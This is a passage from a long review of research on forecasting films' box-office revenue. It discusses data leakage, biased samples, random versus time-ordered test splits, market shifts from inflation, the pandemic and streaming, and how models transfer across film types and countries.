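Dividing one by the other cancels the total, so the "reproduction number" is the number of first-week commenters per negative reviewer. It measures how much the first audiences liked the film, not how fast interest spreads. It can't fall below 1 under these formulas, because the negative reviewers are among the commenters. Yet Xie reports an average of 0.84 for unsuccessful films.

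Leakage can be subtler. Mestyán and colleagues date their forecast to a month before release but use the final number of cinemas, though the number may still change during that month as the public reacts to the advertising. Some of their films had opened abroad in 2009, so part of the Wikipedia activity before the American release may have come from people who had already seen them. An American distributor could legitimately use that information, but it isn't available for a film that nobody has seen.

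Chao and colleagues noticed that some less popular films lack keywords because few people have watched them. The number of keywords therefore partly reflects how successful a film was. Using it makes the model less reliable for new films, because a future hit may have as few keywords before release as an obscure film.

Budgets are a less obvious problem. The published figure is usually the final one, which can include reshoots and overruns that nobody expected when the studio greenlit the film. Many films have no published budget, including 2,171 of the 7,669 in Udandarao and Gupta's original data. If researchers fill these gaps with a zero or an average, a model can learn that a missing budget usually means a small film.

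### Accuracies above 90%

The highest published accuracies generally have one of these explanations. Besides Xie's 96.2%, Shahid and Islam list a random forest by Mundra and colleagues that classified 93.2% of films correctly. They count it as a post-release forecast, and its inputs include the number of users who voted on each film and the ratio of positive to negative tweets.

Shahid and Islam's 92.4% depends heavily on the profits of films that the cast and director made together, and the film being forecast may be one of them. Ghiassi and colleagues' 94.1% relies on advertising spending and screen counts, which a studio can only guess before production. Google's 92% and 94% are R² values.

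Lash and Zhao's model has no obvious data leak, but its 90.4% accuracy is only 11.8 percentage points better than calling every film a failure. Shahid and Islam also cite Sahu and colleagues' 96% accuracy for early forecasts of Indian films, but don't give the model's inputs or the share of films in each class, and the figure means little without them.

### Which films are in the sample

Even without leakage, the choice of films can make forecasting look easier than it is. The clearest case is a sample of top-grossing films, such as Google's 99 or Lee and colleagues' 400, which leaves out most of the films that failed. A forecaster can't know before release which films will be in such a sample.

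Excluding films below a minimum gross also makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new films. Suppose ten films each cost $20 million. Eight of them gross $30 million and two gross $500,000. If researchers drop films that grossed less than $1 million, a model that forecasts $30 million for every film with that budget appears perfectly accurate. If new films follow the same pattern as the original ten, one in five of its forecasts will be 60 times too high. Dey used a minimum of $1 million, and Schreiner and colleagues used $3 million.

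Requiring complete data also favours well-known films, because fewer people fill in the details of obscure ones. Shahid and Islam kept 5,019 of 45,466 films (11%) after removing those that had missing data or were not in English. Udandarao and Gupta kept 71% of their films, and Mestyán and colleagues found Wikipedia pages for 58% of theirs. Researchers could at least report how the films they dropped differ from those they kept, for example in how many cinemas showed them.

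Filling in missing data can be worse when the missing value is the one the model is meant to predict. Kawade used 1,000 of the top-rated films on IMDb and gave the 86 with no revenue figure the median revenue. The model therefore learned partly from invented revenues, and any of those films in the test set would have measured how well it predicted the median rather than what the film earned. Xie capped the most extreme financial figures at the 99th percentile, which removes some of the difficulty of forecasting the biggest hits.

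### Random splits and repeated testing

In a random split, about half of the training films come out after the average test film. For a test film from the first year of the data, nearly all the training films come out later. Ten-fold cross-validation has the same problem because it also assigns films to groups at random.

Training on later films matters most when the model uses names. Udandarao and Gupta's inputs include the director, writer, star and production company, and they found that some people and companies affected the forecast. With a random split, such a model could learn from *The Avengers* (2012) that Marvel Studios makes hits and use that to predict the success of *Iron Man* (2008), the first film that Marvel Studios produced on its own. An investor in 2008 had no such record. The model can also learn from later films how ticket prices, genres and audiences will change. The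 error of Chao and colleagues' model more than doubled on films released after those in their dataset.

A time-ordered split removes these advantages only if the researchers also calculate every feature from earlier films, which Shahid and Islam seem not to have done for their genre forecasts.

Choosing a model by its test score also inflates its reported accuracy. Suppose ten versions of a model would each classify 50% of films correctly in the long run. On a test of 75 films, chance alone typically moves a score by about 5.8 points, so the best of the ten will score about 59% on average if their errors are independent. With 1,000 test films, the best would score about 52%. If researchers publish only the best score, a small test can make one of ten equally accurate models look like a large improvement.

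The problem is worst when researchers test a model on the films they used to fit it. A linear regression with eight useless inputs and 24 films will have an R² of about 8/23, or 0.35, on average. Adjusted R², which Asur and Huberman reported, corrects for this, but not for trying several models and keeping the best one. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar failure in influenza research, where a team that repeated three studies estimating flu cases from Twitter got similar or better results with irrelevant or made-up data. Film researchers could run the same check by shuffling the tweet counts among the films and refitting the model.

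### How to run a sound test

A test of a forecasting model should reproduce what a forecaster would have known and done at the time. It involves these steps:

1. Choose the decision and fix the forecast date. A studio planning its advertising, for example, might need a forecast eight weeks before release.
2. List the films from the release schedule on that date. If the model is meant only for wide releases, select films by their planned number of screens, never by what they later earned.
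3. Freeze the inputs as they stood on that date, including the planned budget and planned screens. Wikipedia keeps dated records of edits and page views, so researchers can do this for old films. For Facebook likes, they have to save the numbers as they go.
4. Train only on films whose results were known by the forecast date. Use these films alone to calculate averages for actors and genres, fill in missing data and set the boundaries between revenue bands.
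5. Choose among versions of the model using slightly later films, then test the chosen version once on films that are later still. For example, researchers could train on films up to 2022, choose the best version on those of 2023 and test it on those of 2024. They can then move every period forward a year and repeat the test.
6. Compare the model with a simple baseline on the same films and the same date. Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 50 films that did report a baseline. The number of cinemas alone gave an R² of 0.68, and adding data from the films' Facebook pages raised it to 0.88.
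7. Report how many films the test left out and why, and give the errors as multiples for each revenue band.

Researchers should group errors by forecast revenue as well as by actual revenue, because a user of the model knows only the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts $50 million for each of 20 films, and they earn between $15 million and $150 million, with an average of $50 million. The forecasts are right on average, but they will seem far too low if researchers look only at the films that earned more than $100 million, and far too high if they look only at those that earned less than $25 million.

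## How accuracy falls on films from later years

Few researchers have tested the same model both on films from its training years and on films released afterwards. The clearest tests come from the Oklahoma State University team that built the nine-band neural network and from Chao and colleagues, who trained a network on posters. Both teams' forecasts were worse for the later films.

### The Oklahoma State networks on films from 2006

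Henry and colleagues trained three networks, each on films from a different period, using Sharda and Delen's inputs and revenue bands. They measured each network's accuracy by 10-fold cross-validation on films from its own period, then tested all three on 347 films from 2006.

| Training films | Exact class, cross-validation | Exact class, 2006 films | Within one class, cross-validation | Within one class, 2006 films |
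|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,380 from 1998–2002 | 56.1% | 45.8% | 88.6% | 86.5% |
| 921 from 2003–2005 | 63.1% | 44.7% | 89.4% | 82.1% |
| 2,301 from 1998–2005 | 54.9% | 49.9% | 87.3% | 86.7% |

Exact-class accuracy fell by 18.4 percentage points for the network trained on films from 2003–2005, by 10.2 points for the one trained on films from 1998–2002, and by 5.0 points for the one trained on films from all the years. Within-one-class accuracy fell by only 7.3, 2.2 and 0.6 points respectively, so many of the extra mistakes were forecasts one class too high or too low.

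The networks ranked in exactly the opposite order in cross-validation and on the 2006 films, so a studio that chose by cross-validation score would have picked the worst network for 2006. The bottom two classified 159 and 155 of the 2006 films correctly, a difference too small to show which was better, but the network trained on all the years classified 173 correctly.

Henry and colleagues also cross-validated a network on the 2006 films alone. It put 69.7% of them in the right band, almost 20 points more than the best of the other three, although it learned from only about 312 films at a time. All four were tested on the same films, so an easier test can't explain the gap. A network trained on other 2006 films learns that year's ticket prices and the share of films in each band. It also learns from star and special-effects ratings that the researchers probably assigned at about the same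 time as those of the test films, whereas their ratings of older films may have followed a slightly different standard. A forecaster in January 2006 could not have trained on that year's results.

A change in the mix of films may explain part of the fall. Henry and colleagues corrected some ratings and added 531 films to the data for 1998–2002, and credited these changes with raising accuracy from Sharda and Delen's 36.9% to 56.1%. The original sample was spread evenly across the box-office bands, but studios don't release enough blockbusters to keep that spread in a much larger sample, so most of the added films were probably small. Films that open on a handful of screens are easier to put in the right band. If small films made up a smaller share of the 2006 releases, accuracy would have fallen even if audiences had not changed.

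SAS's *Live from A2011 blockbuster or flop* (2011), an account of a talk by Delen, reports that the system had 56% exact-class accuracy on films from 2006. None of the three networks trained on earlier years did as well, but by the time of the talk the developers had known the 2006 films' results for several years and could have adjusted the system to them.

### Chao and colleagues' network on films from 2023 and 2024

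Chao and colleagues' network had a loss of 0.3037 on a random test set of films up to 2022, equivalent to missing every film's earnings by a factor of about 6. On 789 films released from April 2023 to December 2024, its loss was 0.7272, equivalent to a factor of about 17. With an error of a factor of 6, a film forecast to earn $10 million would earn about $1.7 million or $60 million. With a factor of 17, it would earn about $0.6 million or $170 million.

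The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 789 films, and the choice could matter a lot. In the random test set, 51% of the films grossed less than $1 million, and their average percentage error was about 4,660%, compared with 57% for films that grossed between $100 million and $1 billion. A sample with more low-grossing films would therefore have a higher loss even if the market had stayed the same.

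This probably can't explain the whole increase. Even if all the error in the random test set came from the films below $1 million, their average loss would be 0.3037 / 0.51, or about 0.59. A new sample made up entirely of such films would then have a loss of about 0.59 at most, which leaves about a third of the increase unexplained unless the new films were even smaller than the tiny films in the old sample.

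Accuracy falls partly because the network treats each release year as a separate label, as if "2019" and "2020" were two different words, and learns what each label means from the films of that year. Release year was the highest-ranked input in one of the paper's measures of importance. No training film came out in 2023 or 2024, so the network could not learn what those labels mean.

That can't be the only cause either, because LLaVA, the general text-and-image model, reads the year as ordinary text and its loss still rose from 0.3028 to 0.7406. LLaVA had a different weakness, since it could no longer draw on anything in its training text about how the test films had performed. The two models got worse by about the same amount despite their different weaknesses, so the most likely shared cause is a change in the market or in the sample of films.

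### What other recent studies tested

Salas Pástor's random forest predicted the exact class for 48.8% of films and came within one class for 80.2%, but these figures don't show how well a model trained on films from before the pandemic predicts later ones. The thesis pools films from 2012–2019 and 2022–2023, so the model could learn from some films of 2023 before it classified others. Training on the films up to 2019 and testing on those from 2022–2023 would have measured this directly.

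The figures also come from cross-validation on 889 films, of which 219 are synthetic. Salas Pástor created these by blending the features of real films, so that every revenue band had the same number of films. A synthetic film in a test group can closely resemble the training films it was blended from, which makes it easy to classify. On 119 real films that Salas Pástor held back, exact-class accuracy was 44.5%, while within-one-class accuracy was almost unchanged at 80.7%.

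Xie reports 95.7% accuracy on films from 2022–2024, but the training set included films from those years and reviews written after release. Even with these advantages, the average percentage error was 32% for films from the pandemic, compared with 21% overall.

Few studies test a model on films released after the ones it was trained on. *Empirical Evidence on Genre-Time Correlation in Box-Office Success Using Exploratory Data Analysis* (2026) compares algorithms by cross-validation and by training on 60%, 70% or 80% of the data. Neither method separates earlier films from later ones unless the films are first sorted by date. *Movie Box ROI Prediction* (2025), a personal project, splits its data chronologically. It also tests features that combine genre with season or with the cast's star power. These features showed patterns in the older data, but they didn't consistently improve the forecasts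 and sometimes made them worse.

### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the films a model learned from and those it is applied to. The inputs can change, as when studios make more superhero films or spend more on each one. The relationship between those inputs and revenue can also change, so that a film with the same genre, cast and budget earns a different amount than it once would have. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls this second kind concept shift and gives the example of a city-centre apartment that lost much of its value during the pandemic, although the apartment had not changed.

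A forecaster can detect a change in the inputs before a film opens by comparing its budget or genre with those of the training films. But a change in how those inputs relate to box-office revenue shows up only in the results of new films, too late to correct the first forecasts it affects.

### Inflation and ticket prices

Rising ticket prices alone can push films into higher revenue bands. The average American cinema ticket rose about 40%, from about $4.70 in 1998 to $6.55 in 2006. A film that grossed $145 million in 1998 would have grossed about $202 million in 2006 with the same number of tickets sold. That would move it up two of Sharda and Delen's bands, from $100–150 million to the blockbuster band.

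*Revisiting predictions of movie economic success* (Donega e Souza, Nishijima and Pires, 2023) converts all budgets and grosses to 2019 dollars using the American consumer price index, and Salas Pástor does the same with 2024 dollars. This removes general inflation, but ticket prices don't always follow it. Between 1998 and 2006 they rose faster than consumer prices, which went up by about 24%, so the same number of tickets would still appear to bring in about 13% more after the adjustment.

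Forecasting the number of tickets sold, as Lee and colleagues did in South Korea, avoids the problem. To predict revenue, the forecaster then multiplies that number by an expected ticket price, which is much easier to predict a year ahead than a film's audience.

### The pandemic and streaming

Worldwide cinema revenue fell by 72% in 2020, according to Xie. No model trained on films up to 2019 could have learned that cinemas would close. Salas Pástor left out 2020 and 2021 as exceptional years, which makes sense for a model of normal years. But a producer who approved a film in 2018 for release in 2020 still faced the closures, so the range around a forecast should allow for such shocks.

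Studios also released fewer films after theaters reopened, 449 in the United States in 2022 compared with 792 in 2019, according to an open textbook from ROTEL. Ticket sales in the United States and Canada fell from $11.4 billion to about $7.4 billion over the same period. Because sales fell by 35% and the number of films by 43%, the average gross per film rose from about $14 million to over $16 million. A forecaster who cut every old forecast by 35% would therefore have predicted too little on average.

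The size of the market is itself hard to forecast. In January 2024, the box-office website The Numbers lowered its forecast for the year from $8.4 billion (*2024 market prediction*, 2024). It expected 127 wide releases. Studios had set dates for 83 films, down from 98 at the same point a year earlier. The market ended the year at about $8.7 billion.

American cinemas used to have a film to themselves for about three months, but streaming has shortened that period. In 2020, the cinema chain AMC agreed to let Universal offer its films for home rental after 17 days, and in 2021 Warner Bros. put its films on its streaming service on the day they opened. If people who would have gone in the fifth week wait to watch at home, the opening weekend makes up a larger share of the total. A film that opens to $30 million will gross $120 million if the opening is a quarter of the total, as it was in the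 late 1990s, but only $90 million if the share is now a third.

Streaming also changes which films reach cinemas. A studio that expects a comedy to sell few tickets can now release it online instead. The comedies that still open in cinemas are the ones studios expect to sell best, so a model trained on all the comedies of the 2000s may underestimate their ticket sales.

### Franchises and other features that change in value

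The regressions on films from the 2000s and early 2010s multiplied the forecast for a sequel by about 1.4. No fixed multiple fits recent sequels well. *Captain Marvel* (2019) grossed about $1.1 billion worldwide and its sequel, *The Marvels* (2023), about $206 million. Chao and colleagues cite *The Flash* (2023), which lost more than $200 million, as a reason to doubt the strategy of making sequels. But *Inside Out 2* (2024) took about $1.7 billion, roughly twice the gross of the 2015 original. The value of a franchise seems to depend on which franchise it is and how recently audiences enjoyed it. A model with a single sequel feature can't capture this, even after retraining.

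Donega e Souza and colleagues tested whether the features that predict success change over time by training separate random forests on 567 wide releases from 2000–2004 and 536 from 2010–2014. The forests classified films by whether their worldwide gross covered their budget. The number of cinemas in the first week was the most important feature in both periods, but the ranking of budget, running time, the number of countries and several genres changed. Rankings can change by chance in samples of this size, so the results suggest that audiences changed but don't prove it.

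The share of films that covered their budgets by this measure changed more clearly, rising from 71% for 2000–2004 to 90% for 2010–2014. A model trained on the earlier films would predict too many failures among the later ones. Accuracy was 86.2% for the earlier period and 94.2% for the later one, but calling every film a success would have been right 71% and 90% of the time. The model's advantage over that rule therefore fell from about 15 percentage points to about 4.

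### When a platform changes its data

Consumer data can become unavailable or change meaning. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. One of the new paid plans cost $5,000 a month for a million tweets, so collecting the 2.89 million tweets that Asur and Huberman used for 24 films would have taken three months and cost $15,000. A studio could pay that, but few academic researchers could afford to repeat the study every year to check whether its formula still worked.

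What a data source measures can also change over time. Since 2015, Wikipedia's page-view counts have excluded traffic it identifies as automated, so counts from 2010 and 2020 aren't quite comparable. If a platform loses users, a film with the same amount of interest gets fewer posts, and a model fitted to the earlier counts will forecast too little revenue. Dividing each film's count by the total for all films opening that month reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if the platform loses one kind of user, such as teenagers, faster than others.

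### Why tree models can't follow a trend

Because tree models can't forecast beyond the revenues they have seen, they fall behind a rising market as their training data get older. Suppose a tree is trained on films from 2015 to 2019, when the average gross rose by $2 million a year from $50 million to $58 million. Its last possible split on release year separates 2019 from the earlier years, so it groups every later film with those of 2019 and forecasts $58 million. If the trend continues, the true average in 2024 is $68 million. Random forests and gradient boosting have the same limit, because each of their trees groups all later years with the last year in its data.

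A linear regression would continue the line and forecast $68 million for 2024. It would also have forecast $60 million for 2020. If the average film's revenue had fallen by 72% that year, as the worldwide market did, it would have been about $16 million. A straight line is therefore safe only for trends that are likely to continue, such as slow growth in ticket prices.

Removing the trend before training usually works better. A forecaster can divide each film's gross by the average gross of the previous year's films, train the trees to predict that ratio, and multiply the result by the latest average. A film with a predicted ratio of 1.5 would get a forecast of $87 million if last year's average was $58 million, and $99 million if it was $66 million, with no change to the trees.

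### What retraining can repair

Xie recommends updating models with new data, and retraining recovers some of the lost accuracy. Training on last year's films updates a model for new ticket prices, new directors and actors, and the current share of films in each revenue band. The model can also learn that a feature has become less predictive, if there are enough new films to show the change.

A single year often has too few sequels to show whether the value of being a sequel has changed. Suppose 30 sequels open in a year and a model's typical error is 0.4 on a base-10 log scale. The average error over those sequels then has an uncertainty of 0.4 / √30, or about 0.07. The value of being a sequel would have to change by around 40% in one year before a forecaster could clearly distinguish the change from chance.

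Adding older films reduces this kind of uncertainty, but brings in years when the market worked differently. In the Oklahoma State tests, adding them helped overall. The network trained on 1998–2005 classified 18 more of the 2006 films correctly than the one trained only on the most recent three years. But adding more films from the same period has a limited benefit. When Chao and colleagues increased their training sample from about 9,000 films to 25,000, the loss on a random test set fell by about 10%, while testing on films from 2023 and 2024 instead more than doubled it.

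Donega e Souza and colleagues warn that adding distant years may not improve accuracy, and they found that some short, recent samples worked as well as long ones. Their results don't settle the question, because the recent samples contain so few failures. The highest accuracy, 96.8%, came from all wide releases since 1980, while wide releases since 1990 gave 89.1%. The first sample contains only 45 more films, which are very unlikely to raise accuracy by almost eight points, so the higher figure probably reflects a problem with the test.

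One compromise is to keep the old films but give them less weight. If the weight halves every four years, a film from 2014 counts for an eighth as much as one from 2026. The forecaster can choose the rate by testing several on the latest year with known results. Another option is to keep the model and update the set of films it compares new ones with. The Comcast baseline of Agah and colleagues compares new films with recently popular titles, so it follows changes in taste without retraining.

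Retraining can't recover data that a platform no longer provides, prepare a model for an event with no precedent, or remove the delay between a forecast and a film's release. A forecast made the week before opening can use results from the previous month. A studio that greenlights a film at the end of 2026 for release at the end of 2028 has to rely on films released by 2026, however often it retrains the model. That two-year gap equals the longest in Chao and colleagues' test on later films.

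## Why a model fitted to some films fails on others

A model can also fail on films that differ in size or kind from its training films, even if they come from the same years. Chao and colleagues grouped their 7,196 test films by actual gross and averaged the percentage errors in each group.

| Actual gross | Test films | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 3,698 | 4,658% |
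| $1–100 million | 3,161 | 93% |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 326 | 57% |
| Over $1 billion | 11 | 52% |

The percentage error of a forecast that is too low can't exceed 100%, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. If a film grosses $5,000 and the forecast is $500,000, the error is 9,900%. Films that open in a handful of cinemas can easily produce such errors, and a few such errors dominate an average. Forecasting zero for every film would give an error of exactly 100% in each band. By this measure, that useless forecast would be far better than the network's for the smallest films and only slightly worse for films that grossed $1–100 million.

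Chao and colleagues take the 52% error to mean a forecast of between $0.48 billion and $1.52 billion for a film that grosses $1 billion, and consider this a good level of accuracy. The lower figure, a miss of $520 million, is much more likely. Very few films have grossed $1.5 billion, and a film usually reaches $1 billion by doing better than similar films, so most forecasts for such films will be too low.

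The network also had few of these films to learn from, about 38 among roughly 25,000 if the training set had the same share of them as the test set. Every film has the same weight in training, so halving the errors on those 38 would hardly change the total error. Collecting more data can't solve this, because the dataset already goes back to 1920 and studios release only a few billion-dollar films in a good year.

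### When the same feature has different effects

Films also differ in how their features relate to revenue. Lehrer and Xie point out that the number of tweets may not relate to revenue in the same way for an action blockbuster as for an art-house drama. Different films attract different people, and opinions may vary more about some films than others. A regression with one fixed coefficient for tweets does not account for these differences, so the size of its errors varies from film to film.

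Suppose each tweet per hour before release is associated with $50,000 of opening revenue for action films but only $10,000 for art-house dramas. A regression fitted to equal numbers of both, with similar tweet counts, would have a coefficient of about $30,000. For an action film and a drama with 100 tweets per hour each, it forecasts $3 million, but the action film takes $5 million and the drama $1 million, so both forecasts are off by $2 million. At 400 tweets per hour, it forecasts $12 million, the films take $20 million and $4 million, and both errors grow to $8 million. The errors grow because the model uses one coefficient for two kinds of film, but a researcher might conclude that films with more tweets are inherently harder to forecast.

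The mix of films in the training data determines which kind the model forecasts well. With nine action films for every drama, the coefficient rises to about $46,000. Forecasts for action films are then 8% too low, but those for dramas are 4.6 times actual revenue. The model would forecast well in a test on a similar mix and fail for a distributor of art-house films, even if the market had not changed. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, can make this worse because it gives large dollar errors the most weight, so the fit favours the films whose revenues vary most.

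A forecaster who knows which kinds of film behave differently can give each kind its own coefficient, or use trees, which can split the films by kind before using the tweet count. Lehrer and Xie's simulations suggest that their hybrid of trees and regressions gains accuracy for this reason. Their earlier study covered only films with budgets of $20–100 million. This reduces the problem but gives the model no evidence about films outside that range.

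Sometimes the groups aren't obvious. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2010), in *Accounting for latent classes in movie box office modeling*, used a finite mixture model, which assumes that a sample contains hidden groups, each with its own regression formula, and estimates the formulas and group sizes together. They applied it to the opening weekends of 1,271 films released in the United States from 2001 to 2009. Two groups fitted much better than one, and a third improved the fit only slightly. The table shows some of their coefficients as multipliers of opening revenue.

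| Change | One formula for all films | Less sensitive group (57.5% of films) | More sensitive group (42.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the budget of a film without major stars | 1.70 | 1.30 | 1.71 |
| R or NC-17 rating instead of G | 0.45 | 1.12 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Release in the last eight weeks of the year instead of the first nine | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

The single formula cuts the forecast for an R-rated film by more than half. That cut is far too large for the less sensitive group, in which ratings made no clear difference, and too small for the more sensitive group, in which R-rated films earned about a fifth as much as otherwise similar G-rated films.

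Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest that hidden groups of films help explain why studies disagree. Published estimates of the exponent on budget range from 0.55 to 1.44, so doubling the budget multiplies the forecast by 1.5 in one study and 2.7 in another. Litman found that winter releases did best, while Sochay later found that summer releases did. A different group of films may have dominated each sample.

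The groups are harder to use in a forecast. Dramas mostly belonged to the more sensitive group and horror films to the less sensitive one, but genre, source material and similar facts explained only about 20% of the variation in group membership. The model also estimates a film's group partly from its actual opening revenue, which a forecaster doesn't have before release.

The groups may partly reflect the number of screens, which wasn't among the features. Distributors often open dramas in a few cinemas at the end of the year to qualify for awards, then expand to more cinemas later, which would explain the very low openings in those weeks. It would also explain why the groups differed less in total gross, although Antipov and Pokryshevskaya attribute this to distributors correcting their marketing during the run.

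Forecasters can check which types of film a model predicts well. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017) built a random forest, then used a regression tree to find the types for which it was more or less accurate. They also replaced the age rating with words from the official reasons for it, which could separate a horror film rated R for violence from a comedy rated R for strong language.

### Two films that the nine-band network missed

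Sharda and Delen (2006), in *How to Predict a Movie's Success at the Box Office*, named two films that their neural network got wrong. It underestimated the box office of *My Big Fat Greek Wedding* (2002) and predicted success for *Waterworld* (1995), which fell short.

*My Big Fat Greek Wedding* was a romantic comedy with no major stars or special effects. It was not a sequel, and it opened in April on just over 100 screens. Judged by the network's seven features, it was a small film. People who saw it recommended it, more cinemas added it for months, and it grossed more than $240 million in the United States and Canada.

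*Waterworld* had nearly all the features the network associated with success, including a major star (Kevin Costner), expensive effects and a summer release. According to De Vany and Walls, it cost $175 million and opened on more than 2,000 screens, but was down to 500 by its tenth week. *Home Alone* opened on about half as many screens and grossed nearly four times as much.

In both cases, the model lacked information about how much people would like the film and what they would tell their friends. None of the seven features measures this, and a larger training set or a better algorithm wouldn't have supplied it. The opening screen count only reflects what cinemas expected. Four other films in De Vany and Walls's data, *Excessive Force*, *Serial Mom*, *Nixon* and *House Party*, opened on about 500 screens but grossed about $0.8 million, $5 million, $9 million and $20 million.

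Sharda and Delen also list blockbusters that the network predicted correctly: *Spider-Man*, *Star Wars: Episode II*, *Shrek*, and the first *Harry Potter* and *Lord of the Rings* films. Four of these five came from famous comics, novels or film series, so most people in the industry would have expected them to be hits. A studio would pay more for a model that could find a surprise hit like *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*, but so far models using pre-release features have been worst at identifying such films.

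### Forecasting in other countries

A model built on American films may also fail abroad. De Silva and Compton applied the method based on Wikipedia page views and screen counts to four other countries, fitting a new regression in each. The best R² was about 0.61 for the United States, 0.57 for Australia (118 films), 0.45 for Germany (105), 0.34 for the United Kingdom (141) and 0.30 for Japan (95). In Japan, the forecast was often double a film's earnings.

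One possible cause is that all English-speaking countries share one Wikipedia. If a film opens first in the United States, American readers raise its page views weeks before the British release. More than 90 films in both the British and Australian samples had a different release date in the United States. In the United Kingdom, R² was highest 50 days before release and then mostly fell, while in the United States it rose as the release approached.

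This can't be the whole explanation. Australia has the same problem, and its results were almost as good as the American ones. Germany and Japan have Wikipedias in their own languages, which should have made the page views more reliable there, but their results were worse than Australia's. De Silva and Compton suggest that people in some countries may not use Wikipedia to choose films. Also, with only about 100 films in a sample, a few hits can change an R² calculated in dollars. De Silva and Compton advise testing such a model on a country's past films before using it there.

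A model built for one market can use local information. *Box Office Forecasting considering Competitive Environment and Word-of-Mouth in Social Networks* (Kim, Hong and Kang, 2017) forecasts the revenue of 175 films in South Korea using what was known at release. It starts with the number of seats on the opening day, then adds features describing the competition, such as how many of the five leading films shared the new film's nationality, genre, rating or distributor. For word of mouth, it uses counts of positive, negative and other posts on Korean social networks in the three weeks before release. The table shows the average percentage error of the forecasts.

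| Information used | First week | First two weeks | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 84% | 84% | 55% |
| Seats and competition | 44% | 62% | 47% |
| Seats and word of mouth | 75% | 53% | 46% |
| All three | 35% | 46% | 37% |
| All three, averaging three machine-learning algorithms | 31% | 33% | 26% |

The first four rows come from linear regression. Data on competition helped most in the first week, when a new film shares the audience with films already showing. Data on word of mouth helped more over two weeks. Over the whole run, the two were about equally useful.

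These errors would probably be higher on new films. Kim and colleagues seem to have chosen the model's features using the same 175 films they later tested it on, with an algorithm that tries many combinations of the 50 candidate features and keeps those with the lowest error. They also left out films with fewer than 100,000 viewers and films whose titles were common words, such as "mother". They haven't tested the model in other countries, and a feature such as nationality may matter less where local films face little foreign competition.

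*Machine Learning for the Analysis and Prediction of Film Performance* (Srinivasan, 2020), a student project at Imperial College London, used data from many countries. Its dataset of about 30,000 films was split at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and each model forecast a film's revenue in every country. The number of cinemas at the opening was the most important feature for North America. The openings in Germany and France each affected the forecast for the other country. A release in Japan also affected the German forecast, which Srinivasan took as a sign that German and Japanese audiences have similar preferences.

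A simpler explanation is that distributors open their most promising films widely in many countries, so a wide opening in Germany is a sign that they expect the film to do well everywhere. In either case, the link is useful to a French distributor only if the film has already opened in Germany or German cinemas have already booked it.

Srinivasan's results also show how an average over many small releases can hide large errors. One neural network's predictions of a film's final gross in a country were off by about $1.3 million on average. When Srinivasan retrained it and tested it on 22 wide American releases, its average error was $17.4 million. The study excluded China and India, two of the world's largest film markets, because their data were poor. Some other records were clearly wrong, including one that listed a film in 731,698 British cinemas when Britain has fewer than 800.

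Missing data can lead researchers to predict something other than box-office success. Moura (2024), in *Predicting Success in Latin-Language Cinema*, collected data on 9,084 films from 2012–2022 in Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and other languages descended from Latin. Too many budgets were missing for Moura to use them, and revenue figures were also sparse, so Moura defined success by an audience-rating score. The best model classified 66% of the test films correctly, compared with 53% for calling every film a hit. This accuracy doesn't show how well the model would predict ticket sales, because a highly rated film can have a small audience. The model also used revenue as an input, so it couldn't make the same forecast before release.

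The number of screens or seats helped predict box office in every country where researchers reported its effect. Attention on Korean social networks also helped, but Wikipedia views predicted poorly in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. None of the researchers applied a formula fitted in one country unchanged in another. Their results therefore show how well the methods transfer between countries, and a fitted model would probably transfer less well.

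### How much uncertainty is unavoidable?

Better data and separate formulas would reduce many of these errors, but De Vany and Walls argue that no model can forecast a film's revenue precisely. Their case rests on the Pareto curve that they fitted to films grossing at least $40 million (in 1982–84 dollars). With a power of α, the average final gross of all films that reach an amount x is

average final gross = x × α / (α − 1)

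With an estimated power-law exponent of 1.91, films that reach a given revenue end up with 2.1 times that amount on average. Films that reach $50 million end up with an average of $105 million, and films that reach $100 million end up with $210 million. Because this ratio is the same however much a film has earned, there is no typical size for a hit. The exponent was 1.72 for films with stars and 2.26 for those without, so the top outcomes vary more for films with stars.

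This argument is weaker than "zero precision" suggests, because the curve has only a modest spread when revenues are compared as ratios. Among films above $40 million, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of revenue is 1 / (1.91 × 2.303), or 0.23, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7. The curve also ignores the films' features, so it shows how much hits differ from one another, not how far a good forecast would miss.

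De Vany and Walls recommend estimating the chance of a given result instead of predicting a single figure. With budget, stars and other features held equal, they found that opening on at least 2,000 screens was associated with a 5.5-percentage-point higher chance of grossing $50 million, and a run of at least ten weeks with a 7.3-point higher chance. A long run is partly a result of success, because cinemas keep films that are selling tickets, though De Vany and Walls took its effect as evidence that audiences make hits.

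They argue that the cause is word of mouth, through which each person's choice affects later ones and the same starting point can lead to many different outcomes. Film data can't test this directly, because each film is released only once.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, released the same songs to several separate audiences. On their website, 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

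The first experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among independent listeners, who couldn't see the download counts. In all eight worlds where listeners could see the counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the independent listeners. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent listeners. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

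Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Across worlds, the best songs varied most in their share of downloads, and those in the middle varied most in rank. The worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of people, so a forecaster could not have predicted which songs would win in a particular world by learning more about either. Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts fail to predict hits because people influence each other, and that skill and information can't remove this limit.

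The experiment shows that this kind of uncertainty exists, but not how large it is for films. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media all play a part. But the songs were all unknown and started on equal terms. A new film in a popular series starts with millions of fans and thousands of screens, which should make its opening easier to predict than how well a song by an unknown band does. *My Big Fat Greek Wedding* started out more like the songs.

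### What late consumer data can and can't narrow

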